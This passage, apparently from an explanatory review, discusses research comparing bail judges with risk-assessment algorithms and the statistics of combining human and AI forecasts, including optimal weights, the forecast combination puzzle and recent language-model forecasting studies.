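Judges in this city work rotating shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place get a judge almost at random. Each judge should therefore see a similar mix of defendants, and researchers can learn from differences in how many each one releases. Suppose three judges each handle 1,000 defendants whom the algorithm would release.

| Judge | Share released | Misconduct among those released |
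|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 11% |
| B | 80% | 14% |
| C | 90% | 17% |

The misconduct rate rises by 3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the release rate. If the line continues, the misconduct rate reaches 20% at a release rate of 100%, and this 20% is the misconduct rate the algorithm would have had. Angelova and colleagues drew such a line for a series of score cutoffs, which gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate in the judges' range.

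They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who ranks defendants by risk in the same order as the algorithm, but prefers to release fewer people, will override it often and still have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm would at that lower release rate. Only a judge who ranks defendants differently can do better or worse, so the comparison separates skill at prediction from a general preference for leniency or strictness.

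The method depends on the line continuing to a 100% release rate. For defendants with low scores, the line needs little extending, because some judges release nearly all of them. When the researchers extended the line only to the most lenient judge's release rate and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants, their main result hardly changed.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

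In the 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges (standard error 6 points) released defendants who committed more misconduct than those the algorithm would have chosen at the same release rate. On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher under the judges.

The algorithm was a simple points system, and a more sophisticated one would have beaten an estimated 95% of the judges. The result also held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Earlier, Kleinberg and co-authors (2018) similarly found that an algorithm could substantially outperform bail judges working alone. Rambachan has since developed methods for identifying prediction mistakes in records like these. Angelova and colleagues add that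 judges make such mistakes even when they can see an algorithm's prediction.

They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. It rests on comparing the 15.9% of released defendants who committed misconduct with the estimated 14.7% of all defendants who would have done so if the judges had released everyone. The second figure can be lower only if the detained defendants were safer, on average, than the released ones. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, the two figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. But the 14.7% has a standard error of 1 point, so the detained defendants may have been as risky as the released ones.

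The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck does not explain all of the variation, because judges' results in the first half of the period predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

### What separates the two groups

The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify exactly who belongs to the 10%. To compare better and worse judges, the researchers called a judge low-skill if there was at least a 90% chance that the judge did worse than the algorithm, and high-skill otherwise. A judge with an 80% chance of doing worse therefore counts as high-skill. As a group, the high-skill judges still had 1.5 points less misconduct than the algorithm, while the low-skill judges had 3.5 points more. The overall average was 2.4 points more, which implies that the high-skill group handled about a fifth of the cases and is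 therefore broader than the 10%.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, political affiliation, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor did not predict skill. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this could be due to chance, because the standard error was 12 points and several other characteristics were tested.

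The difference seems to come from the private information. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the facts the algorithm uses, then estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if the judges had always followed those predictions. The estimated rates were nearly the same for the two groups and slightly above the algorithm's. The high-skill judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct than estimated, and the low-skill judges' decisions led to more.

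Some of the low-skill judges' errors came from giving particular facts the wrong weight. They were less likely than high-skill judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though these facts are not especially predictive of misconduct, and more likely to release people whose reports noted aggravating factors, which are especially predictive. But these habits account for only about 1 of their 3.5 extra points, even when the model uses the private information in the report. Most of the extra points came from decisions the model could not predict, which suggests that the judges were inconsistent.

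Judges may be inconsistent partly because they remember shocking cases. The researchers examined judges' decisions in the four shifts after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Low-skill judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate rose by 0.2 points. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the evidence that the two groups reacted differently is only suggestive.

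High-skill judges may also have prevented some misconduct through the conditions they set. They were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, while low-skill judges relied more on money bail. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, part of the high-skill judges' advantage came from changing what defendants did, and an algorithm that copied only their release decisions would not get the same results.

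In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting money bail, and less to demographic facts such as race. Most judges did more harm than good by departing from the algorithm, but a few added something it lacked, so a policy on who makes the final decision would have to distinguish between the two groups.

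### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results for a different algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge chooses between cash bail, where the arrested person must deposit money to be released, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, new crime and new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns these scores and some local considerations into a recommendation. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw it.

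The 2024 version of the study by Ben-Michael and colleagues reports on 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decision agreed with the recommendation in 75% of cases when the judge saw it and in 70% when the judge did not. An error in this trial is either a signature bond for someone who then commits misconduct or cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, because it depends on how people given cash bail would have behaved without it.

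Randomisation still lets researchers tell whether the total number of errors changed. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people. In the group without the recommendation, 750 get a signature bond, of whom 150 commit misconduct and 600 don't. In the group with it, 760 get one, of whom 155 commit misconduct and 605 don't. The second group has 5 more cases of missed misconduct. Because people were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number who wouldn't commit misconduct if given a signature bond. If 5 more of them got one in the second group, 5 fewer got unnecessary cash bail. The total number of errors is therefore the same in both groups, although nobody knows what it is.

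In the trial, the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Seeing the recommendation changed how often the judge agreed with it by less than 6 percentage points, so a large change in accuracy was unlikely. The researchers analysed interim data, and the 2024 version of the paper describes the results as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final findings.

### The algorithm without the judge

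No group in the trial had its bail set by the algorithm alone, but the researchers could calculate limits on how well it would have done. In 943 cases, the judge did not see the recommendation. In 195 of these, the judge chose a signature bond when the algorithm would have required cash bail, and in 89 the judge required cash bail when the algorithm would have chosen a signature bond. The outcomes are known for the 195 but not for the 89.

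The algorithm compares best with the judge if all 89 people would have behaved well on a signature bond, which would make the judge wrong about every one. Even then, the algorithm would make more errors than the judge unless at least 53 of the 195 (27%) committed misconduct. Across the trial, 18% of people missed court, 25% committed a new crime and 5% committed a new violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm had a significantly higher error rate than the judge for the two less common outcomes, missed court dates and violent crime. Their full calculation also uses the characteristics of each case and the cases in which the judge was given the recommendation.

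The method works for any rule that can be applied to the recorded cases, including one not used in the trial. The researchers also tested a large language model in place of the judge, and it classified cases worse than the judge did.

### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies measured different things. One found that most judges would do better if they followed the algorithm, and the other found that an algorithm would make more errors than the judge.

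| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The city's own risk score | Public Safety Assessment |
| Decision | Release or detention | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Misconduct | Missed court or new arrest, combined | Missed court, new crime and new violent crime, each separately |
| Comparison | Judges with the score against the algorithm | The judge with the score, the judge without it and the algorithm |
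| Algorithm's cutoff | Moved to match each judge's release rate | The recommendation as it stands |
| Costs of the two errors | Not needed, since release rates are equal | Equal in the main comparison |
| Main assumption | Misconduct rates continue along a line | The score affects people only through the judge's decision |

The cutoff for recommending cash bail matters most. In Dane County, the algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of the 943 cases, while the judge required it in 25%. When the two kinds of error count equally, cash bail is the better choice only for people who are more likely than not to commit misconduct. Few people are that risky, so an algorithm that recommends cash bail more often than the judge will usually make more errors, even if it ranks people by risk more accurately.

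Suppose 20 of 100 people would commit misconduct on a signature bond. The table compares a judge with an algorithm that ranks people better but has a stricter cutoff.

| | Cash bail | Unnecessary cash bail | Missed misconduct | Total errors | Misconduct rate on signature bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 17 | 12 | 29 | 16% |
| Algorithm, own cutoff | 37 | 24 | 7 | 31 | 11% |
| Algorithm, judge's rate of cash bail | 25 | 15 | 10 | 25 | 13% |

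In Dane County, the algorithm made more errors than the judge when it used its own cutoff. In the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm's decisions led to less misconduct than the judge's at the same rate of cash bail. Both findings could hold for the same algorithm in the same court. The Dane County finding would reverse if a case of unnecessary cash bail counted as less than about 0.7 of a missed case of misconduct, because the algorithm produces 7 more cases of unnecessary cash bail and 5 fewer missed cases of misconduct.

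Angelova and colleagues found large differences between judges in a mid-Atlantic city, whereas the 2024 version of the Dane County study describes the same judge deciding with and without the recommendation. If that judge resembles the best 10% in the mid-Atlantic city, the results agree even more closely. Every judge in that city saw the score, so only the Dane County trial directly tests whether seeing it helps. The results would conflict only if there were evidence that the Dane County algorithm also ranks people worse than the judge does, and its higher error rate alone doesn't show that.

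### A new recommendation with an old prediction

Both algorithms give judges a prediction and a recommendation together. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studies a case where judges had the prediction first and got the recommendation later. Judges in Kentucky could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new policy recommended that they not set money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but the risk levels were still calculated the same way.

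Albright compared how bail decisions changed for these defendants and for high-risk defendants, who received no such recommendation. Decisions without money bail became about 50% more common for the low and moderate groups. Near the boundary between moderate and high risk, where defendants on either side have similar scores, the increase was about 40%.

These figures overstate the effect of the recommendation, because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. To estimate how often, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. She compared how sharply bail decisions changed there before and after the policy, and the results suggested that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she estimates that the recommendation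 made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases.

She also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed court dates. A judge learns almost nothing new about them from the label "low risk", yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points.

The recommendation gave judges who already knew the risk level no reason to change their predictions of misconduct. Albright attributes the change in their decisions to reduced liability. If a judge follows a recommendation and the defendant commits a crime, some of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, since judges may also have seen the recommendation as official guidance about how much risk to accept. Under either explanation, the recommendation changed how judges weighed the consequences of their decisions.

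### When a recommendation changes the cost

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this effect. As in the medical examples, the threshold for acting depends on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If misconduct after release is four times as bad as unnecessary detention, the judge should detain defendants whose risk exceeds 20% (odds of 1:4). The model adds a penalty for mistakes made against the recommendation. The table shows the threshold if this penalty makes either mistake twice as bad for the judge.

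| Recommendation | Cost of unnecessary detention | Cost of misconduct after release | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Detain | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| Release | 2 | 4 | 33% |

A judge might detain a defendant with a 15% risk if the algorithm recommends detention, but release one with a 30% risk if it recommends release, even though the judge's risk estimates already take the algorithm's evidence into account. McLaughlin and Spiess show that such a judge follows the algorithm too closely and makes less use of private information. They also examine algorithms that sometimes withhold a recommendation, one of several designs that account for people following some recommendations and not others.

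Researchers can't distinguish this effect from a change in belief by looking only at decisions. Suppose a recommendation to detain is evidence that should double the odds of misconduct. One judge gives this evidence its full weight and detains when the final odds exceed 1:4, which means the odds before the recommendation (the prior odds) exceeded 1:8. Another judge gives it no weight but fears blame, and detains when the prior odds exceed 1:8. The two judges make identical decisions about every defendant who gets this recommendation.

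A judge can also override the algorithm without distrusting it. In the mid-Atlantic city, the figures imply that about 29% of defendants whom judges released against a recommendation to detain committed misconduct, compared with about 14% of those released in line with the algorithm. A judge who believes that a defendant's risk is 29%, but considers an unnecessary detention half as bad as misconduct, should release the defendant, because detention is justified on that view only when the risk exceeds 33%. The frequent overrides of recommendations to detain could therefore reflect a different view of how bad unnecessary detention is compared with misconduct.

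Angelova and colleagues matched release rates, which removes the effect of a general preference for leniency, but not of a fear of blame that depends on the recommendation. A judge who applies a risk threshold of 11% to some defendants and 33% to others doesn't release people in order of risk. This fear probably doesn't explain why most judges did worse than the algorithm, because it would have made their decisions more like the algorithm's. But it could have kept the better judges from acting on some of what they knew.

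Overrides are even harder to interpret at sentencing. Angelova and colleagues, citing Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, note that sentencing judges may pursue several aims, while algorithms often predict outcomes relevant to only some of them. For example, a judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still choose a short sentence because young people are less to blame for what they do. A researcher who counted only reoffending would record that sentence as a failure to use the score, even if the judge had given its prediction the right weight. Albright cites Stevenson and Doleac's study among evidence that decision-makers may respond to an algorithm differently depending on the age or social status of the person they are judging.

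## Fixed formulas that combine human and model forecasts

A judge who sees a risk score mentally combines it with other facts, and nobody can observe how much the score counted. An organisation can instead collect the human's and the AI's forecasts separately, then combine them by a fixed rule, such as a plain average. The person still contributes what they know but no longer decides how much weight the AI gets.

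The person has to commit to a forecast before seeing the AI's. Suppose an AI forecasts sales of 120, and a manager who would have said 100 sees this first and moves 30% of the way, to 106. The average of 106 and 120 is 113, so the AI gets a weight of 0.65 instead of 0.5. Other managers might move 10% or 80% of the way, so the AI's real weight would vary from person to person. After collecting both forecasts, the organisation applies the rule and stores the forecasts with the eventual outcome so it can check the weights later.

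For probabilities, the rule can work on the log-odds, like the logistic regression that combined the radiologists' unassisted reports with the AI's predictions.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, with weights based on each set's past errors. They concluded that the combination can have a lower mean squared error than either original. Their formula for the best weights, given in the first section, uses the spread of each forecast's errors and the correlation between the two sets of errors.

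Twenty years later, Clemen reviewed more than 200 publications and noted that in many studies the plain average had performed best or almost best. One large competition tested forecasting methods on 1,001 economic time series and included two ways of combining them. Both combinations did well, and the plain average did better. Clemen asked why the average works so well and when other methods beat it.

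Stock and Watson's *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (2004) found the same pattern in data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, were the least sensitive to how well each forecast had recently performed. Stock and Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle. It is puzzling because the formula's possible weights include equal weights, so the best weights can't do worse than a plain average.

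Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, point out that forecasters have to estimate the best weights from a limited number of past cases. The errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy by more than the best weights would improve it. Claeskens and colleagues later supplied the theory behind this explanation.

### What a wrong weight costs

The variance of the combined error is a U-shaped curve in w, the weight on the AI. The number that multiplies w² in its formula is

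D = s_h² + s_a² − 2r·s_h·s_a

where s_h and s_a are the spreads of the human's and the AI's errors and r is their correlation. D is also the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Any curve of this shape can be rewritten around its lowest point, the best weight w*:

variance at w = variance at w* + (w − w*)² × D

Missing the best weight by e therefore adds e² × D to the mean squared error. A miss of 0.1 adds a twenty-fifth as much error as a miss of 0.5. Even a large miss adds little if the two forecasts rarely differ much, because D is then small.

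A plain average uses a weight of 0.5, which is always the same distance from w*, while an estimated weight's distance from w* varies with the data used to estimate it. If the estimated weight is right on average and independent of the new forecasts, its errors add its variance times D to the expected squared error. The plain average therefore does better when (w* − 0.5)² is smaller than that variance.

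To estimate the weight, an analyst can regress the human's past errors on the difference between the human's errors and the AI's. The slope is the estimated weight. With n past cases, its variance is about V / (n × D), where V is the variance of the combined error at the best weight. Multiplying by D gives the expected cost of estimation:

cost of estimating the weight ≈ V / n

Estimating the weight from 30 past cases makes the variance about 3% larger than it would be with the best weight. The table compares this increase with the increase from averaging, for two pairs of independent forecasts.

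| | Human's spread 6, AI's 5 | Human's spread 10, AI's 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight on the AI | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Error variance with the best weight | 14.75 | 20.00 |
| Error variance with a plain average | 15.25 | 31.25 |
| Cost of averaging | 0.50 | 11.25 |
| Past cases needed for estimated weights to do better | about 30 | about 2 |

When the human and the AI are about equally accurate, the best weight is so close to one half that estimating it precisely brings little benefit. When one is twice as accurate as the other, even a very short record is enough to estimate a useful weight. The approximation slightly understates how many cases are needed. If the errors are normally distributed, the exact increase in error from estimating the weight is V / (n − 2), which raises the required numbers of cases to 32 and 4.

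Simulations by Claeskens and colleagues, using 30 past observations, are consistent with this calculation. When the two forecasts were equally accurate, the error variance was 3–4% higher with estimated weights than with a plain average. When the best weight was far from one half, estimated weights reduced the variance by up to about 15%.

The derivation assumes that both forecasts are unbiased and that the spreads and the correlation are the same in new cases as in past ones. Stock and Watson found the success of simple averages hard to explain in a stable environment, so changing conditions may also help explain it. The puzzle can also be overstated. Smith and Wallis re-examined an earlier example from Stock and Watson and found that the simple average's advantage had no practical significance.

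### Ignoring the overlap on purpose

Smith and Wallis also support a common recommendation to ignore the correlation when estimating weights. The AI's weight is then s_h² / (s_h² + s_a²). This apparent correlation neglect can be sensible when the record is short, because a high correlation makes the full formula very sensitive to chance.

Suppose the human and the AI are equally accurate and their errors correlate at 0.8. The best weight is 0.5, and both formulas would give this weight with unlimited data. With 30 past cases and normally distributed errors, the estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.27 under the full formula and about 0.05 under the simpler one. The full formula's estimate will therefore often be below 0.25 or above 0.75.

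The research that Clemen reviewed supports the simpler formula, which ignores the correlation between the errors. Newbold and Granger found in 1974 that weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly. In Bunn and Topping's simulations, ignoring the correlation helped when there were fewer than 30 observations and the errors were positively correlated and similar in size. In simulations by Claeskens and colleagues, the simpler formula did at most about 1% worse than plain averaging when averaging was best, and kept most of the gain over averaging when it wasn't.

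Ignoring the correlation does more harm when the two forecasts are strongly correlated and one is much more accurate than the other. Even then, the loss of accuracy can be modest, as in the earlier example with spreads of 10 and 5 and a correlation of 0.5.

### When averaging is worse than the AI alone

A plain average can be less accurate than the better of the two forecasts. Let k be the human's error spread divided by the AI's. The average has a larger error variance than the AI alone when k² + 2rk is greater than 3, which means

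k > √(3 + r²) − r

| Error correlation r | Averaging hurts once the human's spread exceeds the AI's by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 |

If the human's errors are unrelated to the AI's, averaging their forecasts still helps even when the human's errors are 70% larger. If the human and the AI work from the same material and their errors correlate at 0.8, averaging hurts once the human's errors are more than 11% larger. The same limits apply when the AI is the weaker forecaster.

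When the human's and the AI's errors are independent, with spreads of 10 and 5, combining their forecasts can beat using the AI alone, though a plain average does not. The plain average has a spread of 5.59, compared with 5.00 for the AI. The combined spread is lowest, at 4.47, when the AI's weight is 0.80. It rises symmetrically on either side, so any weight between 0.60 and 1 beats the AI alone. Three parts AI to one part human, for example, gives a spread of 4.51. A rough idea of who is more accurate is therefore often enough to choose a good weight.

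People can sometimes judge how much weight each forecaster deserves. Clemen describes a study by Ashton and Ashton of advertising sales forecasts by executives at *Time* magazine. Weights based on the chief executive's opinion of each forecaster's precision beat the plain average, but weights based on each forecaster's position in the company did not.

### Managers, meteorologists and simple rules

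The best-known test of a formula that combines human and model forecasts comes from business. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, studied five forecasting situations where a company had both a simple database model and a manager's prediction. The combination always beat both the model alone and the manager alone. R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, was on average 0.09 higher for the combination than for the better of the two, a 16% improvement that implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. That figure comes from cross-validated models, which the researchers tested on data they hadn't used to fit them. Blattberg and Hoch separately assessed the rule of thumb in the paper's subtitle, *50% Model + 50% Manager*.

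The managers therefore knew something that the models didn't. In a study by Clemen and Murphy, weather forecasters' probabilities of rain also contained information that was missing from the statistical forecasts available to them, but the forecasters did not make full use of those statistical forecasts. A formula should help most in this situation, because it keeps the person's information and corrects the weight on the model.

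Including an expert does not always improve a combined forecast. Clemen lists several studies of livestock prices by Bessler and Brandt. The best forecast for hogs was a plain average of an economic model, a time-series model and an expert, but including the expert did not help for cattle or broiler chickens. In a later study of hog prices, the expert did worse than a naive forecast.

Macroeconomic forecasters often adjust a model's output by hand. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that these adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with significant exceptions. The improvements show that forecasters had useful information. The article doesn't test whether adjusting by hand is better than a formula, because it compares the adjusted forecasts with the models' own, not with an average of the two.

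The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that equal weights can also beat estimated ones within a single model. One example in his paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) was predicting the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois. People's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. A regression that estimated a weight for each of the students' characteristics reached 0.57 on students it hadn't been fitted to. Putting the characteristics on a common scale and adding them up with equal weights reached 0.60. Someone still had to choose the characteristics and decide whether each one counted for or against a student.

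Clemen reports that even a formula that imitates an expert virtually always predicts new outcomes better than the expert's own judgements do. Researchers fit a regression that predicts the expert's judgements from the facts the expert saw, and then use it in the expert's place. The formula gives the same facts the same weight every time, while people are inconsistent, as many of the bail judges appeared to be.

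### Combining labels instead of numbers

A formula can't average answers such as "cat" and "dog", but it can use how often people give each label when each answer is true. Suppose an image classifier gives a blurred photograph a 40% chance of showing a cat, 50% a dog and 10% a bear. A person says "cat". In past cases, people said "cat" for 80% of cats, 20% of dogs and 10% of bears. If the person's errors are unrelated to the classifier's, Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the matching rate:

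- Cat: 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32
- Dog: 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10
- Bear: 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

Dividing by the total of 0.43 gives a 74% chance of a cat, so the combined answer is the person's rather than the classifier's. The result also depends on the person's confidence. If people say "cat" with low confidence for 15% of cats, 10% of dogs and 5% of bears, a low-confidence "cat" gives only a 52% chance of a cat.

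Steyvers and colleagues extended this method in *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity* (2022) to also estimate how strongly the human's and the machine's confidence are correlated. They applied it to people and neural networks that sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. A human paired with a machine could be more accurate than two humans or two machines, even if the human was less accurate than the machine or the reverse, as long as the accuracy gap stayed within a limit set by that correlation. Averages of numerical forecasts have a similar limit. Including people's confidence ratings made the combination more accurate.

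### Whether humans still improve AI forecasts

Most recent evidence on combining human forecasts with those of language models concerns yes-or-no questions about future events. Researchers usually grade the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. As before, a weight that differs from the best one by e makes the score worse by e² times the average squared difference between the human's and the model's probabilities.

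*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several language-model agents independently search the news and forecast the same event, and a supervisor agent then looks into their disagreements. On ForecastBench, a public benchmark, the system performed as well as superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. On 1,610 harder questions from heavily traded prediction markets, it was slightly less accurate than the market price, which reflects the bets of many people. Combining the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI forecast, was more accurate than using either alone. But on ForecastBench's market questions, the combined forecast was less accurate than the AI forecast alone.

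*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested four language models on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best language model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. Adding the language models' forecasts to the existing ones still improved them by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The table shows the results for the four human sources.

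| Source | Questions | Brier score of the market or crowd | With the language models | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (market) | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | 0.6% |
| Manifold (market) | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | 5.1% |
| ForecastBench (crowd) | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 | 5.2% |
| INFER (crowd) | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | 6.7% |

The improvement for Polymarket could be due to chance. The existing forecasts contributed far more than the language models. The best combination of the four language models alone scored 0.0873, and adding the existing forecasts improved this by 16%, to 0.0732. About a tenth of the questions had a statistical forecast instead of a human one, so people didn't produce all of that gain.

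The language models also seemed to matter less on questions where more people had taken part. Their combined weight was 0.20 for the quarter of market and crowd questions with the lowest participation and 0.03 for the quarter with the highest. However, this fall may reflect when the questions were asked, because the method set each question's weights from its source and date, not its participation. Better evidence comes from a separate test on the later questions from each group, in which the language models lowered the Brier score by 0.0020 for the lowest participation and by only 0.0002 for the highest.

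These results may understate what current AI systems can add, because Tiwari and colleagues used openly available gpt-oss and Llama models without web search. They made the forecasts after the events had happened. The models' training data ended at least 31 days before each forecast date, but the researchers can't rule out that some outcomes leaked in. In a final test on 1,173 newer questions, the improvement was of similar size but could have been due to chance.

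Human forecasts therefore still added accuracy in most of these comparisons, but they came from crowds and markets. A single expert usually makes larger errors than a crowd and should get less weight. If an organisation has one expert and a strong AI, a plain average of their forecasts could easily be less accurate than the AI's forecast alone.

Replacing the human with more AIs may not improve a combined forecast. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven language models made such similar football forecasts that their average beat a typical model's forecast by only 0.0047 on the Brier score, about 1%. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which used 113 questions from a forecasting tournament for AIs, found that combinations work best when their members are accurate and make different errors. Including human forecasters is one way to get different errors.

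Language models also have trouble weighting forecasts. When Alur and colleagues had one read several AI forecasts and produce a final estimate, it gave outliers too much weight and did substantially worse than a plain average of them all.

The research also supports collecting the two forecasts separately. When Tiwari and colleagues showed language models the existing forecast before asking for their own, the maximum gain possible from combining the forecasts fell by about half. The same could happen with people who see an AI's forecast first, because their own forecasts would then add less new information.

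### Exaggerated reports

People who know the formula can try to manipulate it. Suppose a manager thinks sales will be 120, expects the AI to forecast 100, and wants the final figure to be 120. If w is the AI's weight, the manager needs to report

(120 − w × 100) / (1 − w)

If the AI forecasts 100 and the manager wants a combined forecast of 120, the manager would report 140 under equal weights and 200 if the AI's weight is 0.8. The less the human's forecast counts, the more they have to exaggerate. A manager might do this out of overconfidence or because a higher forecast brings a bigger budget, and one who guesses the AI's forecast correctly can cancel its effect entirely. Hiding the AI's forecast makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, since an experienced manager may know roughly what the AI will forecast.

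Re-estimating the weights does not solve the problem. If exaggeration makes the manager's reports less accurate, re-estimation will reduce their weight, which gives the manager a reason to exaggerate more.

A better remedy is to reward people for the accuracy of their own report instead of the final figure. Someone who believes an event has probability q and reports x can expect a Brier score of

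(x − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The person's report doesn't affect the last term, so the best report is x = q. A person who believes 70% but reports 90% expects to lose 0.04 by doing so. If the reward depended instead on an equally weighted average of the two forecasts, and the person expected the AI to say 50%, reporting 90% would bring the average to the 70% they believe. Rewarding the report works only if the person cares more about the reward than about the final figure.

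### Rare facts that decide a case

A person sometimes knows a fact that makes the AI's forecast irrelevant. Alur and colleagues give the example of a statistical model that values a building by comparing it with similar properties. A news article then reports that a nearby building is slowly tilting because its foundation is shifting. A person can see at once that this will lower the property's value, but it is hard to put into the model. A language model that searches the news could find the article, but it would miss anything only the expert had seen or heard.

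A fixed formula discounts the human's forecast by the same amount even when the human knows something important that the AI doesn't. Suppose the human's and the AI's errors are independent, with standard deviations of 10 and 5, and the formula gives the AI a weight of 0.8. In one case in 100, a fact that only the human knows moves the true value up or down by 60. The AI misses this change, which shifts the combined forecast 48 away from the truth and raises the expected squared error in those cases to 2,324. The average squared error across all cases rises from 20 to 43. It would be about 21 if the human's forecast replaced the formula in just those cases.

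But people may also override the formula without such a fact. In an ordinary case, using the human's forecast instead of the formula raises the squared error from 20 to 100, an increase of 80. A justified override reduces it by 2,224. Overriding therefore reduces the average error if at least one override in 29 is justified. If the decisive facts moved the true value by only 20, nearly one in three would have to be justified. An exception to the formula makes sense for large, specific and checkable facts, and much less sense for a general feeling that this case is different.

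### Weights that go out of date

Companies update AI systems often, and an update can make the old weights wrong. Suppose the human and the AI both had an error spread of 10, so the organisation chose a plain average. If a new version cuts the AI's spread to 5, the average has a spread of 5.59, and the organisation would do better to use the AI alone. An update can also make the AI less accurate. Suppose the organisation had given the AI a weight of 0.8, and a new version raised its spread from 5 to 20. The combined forecast would then have a spread of 16, compared with 11 for a plain average and 10 for the human alone.

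An organisation that has stored its human forecasts and the outcomes can run the new model on old cases and estimate new weights immediately. This works only if the new model did not learn those outcomes in training, so Tiwari and colleagues required a gap between the end of a model's training data and the date of each question.

When there are few suitable cases, the weights can move gradually. Tiwari and colleagues mix the weights estimated for one source with those estimated for all sources together. With n past cases from a source, its own weights count for n / (n + 50), which is 17% after 10 cases, 50% after 50 and 80% after 200. An organisation could use the same method to move from equal weights toward estimated ones after each update. If the AI's estimated weight were 0.80, the weight in use would be 0.55 after 10 cases and 0.74 after 200. The formula moves the weights cautiously,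 and a number smaller than 50 would be better where the AI is clearly much more accurate than the human.

The human's forecasts can change too. If experts start to consult a language model before they report, their errors may become smaller but also more like the AI's. Suppose an expert's errors were 1.5 times as large as the AI's and uncorrelated with them, and consulting a similar model reduces this to 1.2 times but raises the correlation to 0.8. Averaging the two forecasts used to be more accurate than using the AI's alone, but it is now less accurate, even though the expert has improved.

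## Ways to correct the weights

A fixed formula can set the weights instead of a person. Where a person must make the decision and take responsibility for it, an organisation can instead change what that person sees, when they see it, or what they know about their own accuracy. The remedy has to fit the error, because someone who double counts evidence may become less accurate if training persuades them to trust the AI more.

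### Giving every prediction the same weight

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, study what they call naive advice weighting, in which people average their own forecast with an algorithm's and give the algorithm the same weight every time. This is a mistake because the right weight depends on whether the person knows something about the case that the algorithm doesn't.

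Suppose an algorithm correctly forecasts sales from a product's price and past sales. A manager uses the same facts less well and forecasts 10 sales too few. Sometimes the manager also knows of a local festival that will add 40 sales.

| | Algorithm | Manager | Plain average | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festival | 100 | 130 | 115 | 140 |
| No festival | 100 | 90 | 95 | 100 |

Changing the weight wouldn't solve this, because 140 is higher than both forecasts. The manager should start from the algorithm's forecast of 100 and add 40 if there is a festival. But the manager has to know that this forecast excludes the festival. If it were already 140 because of the festival, adding 40 would count the festival twice.

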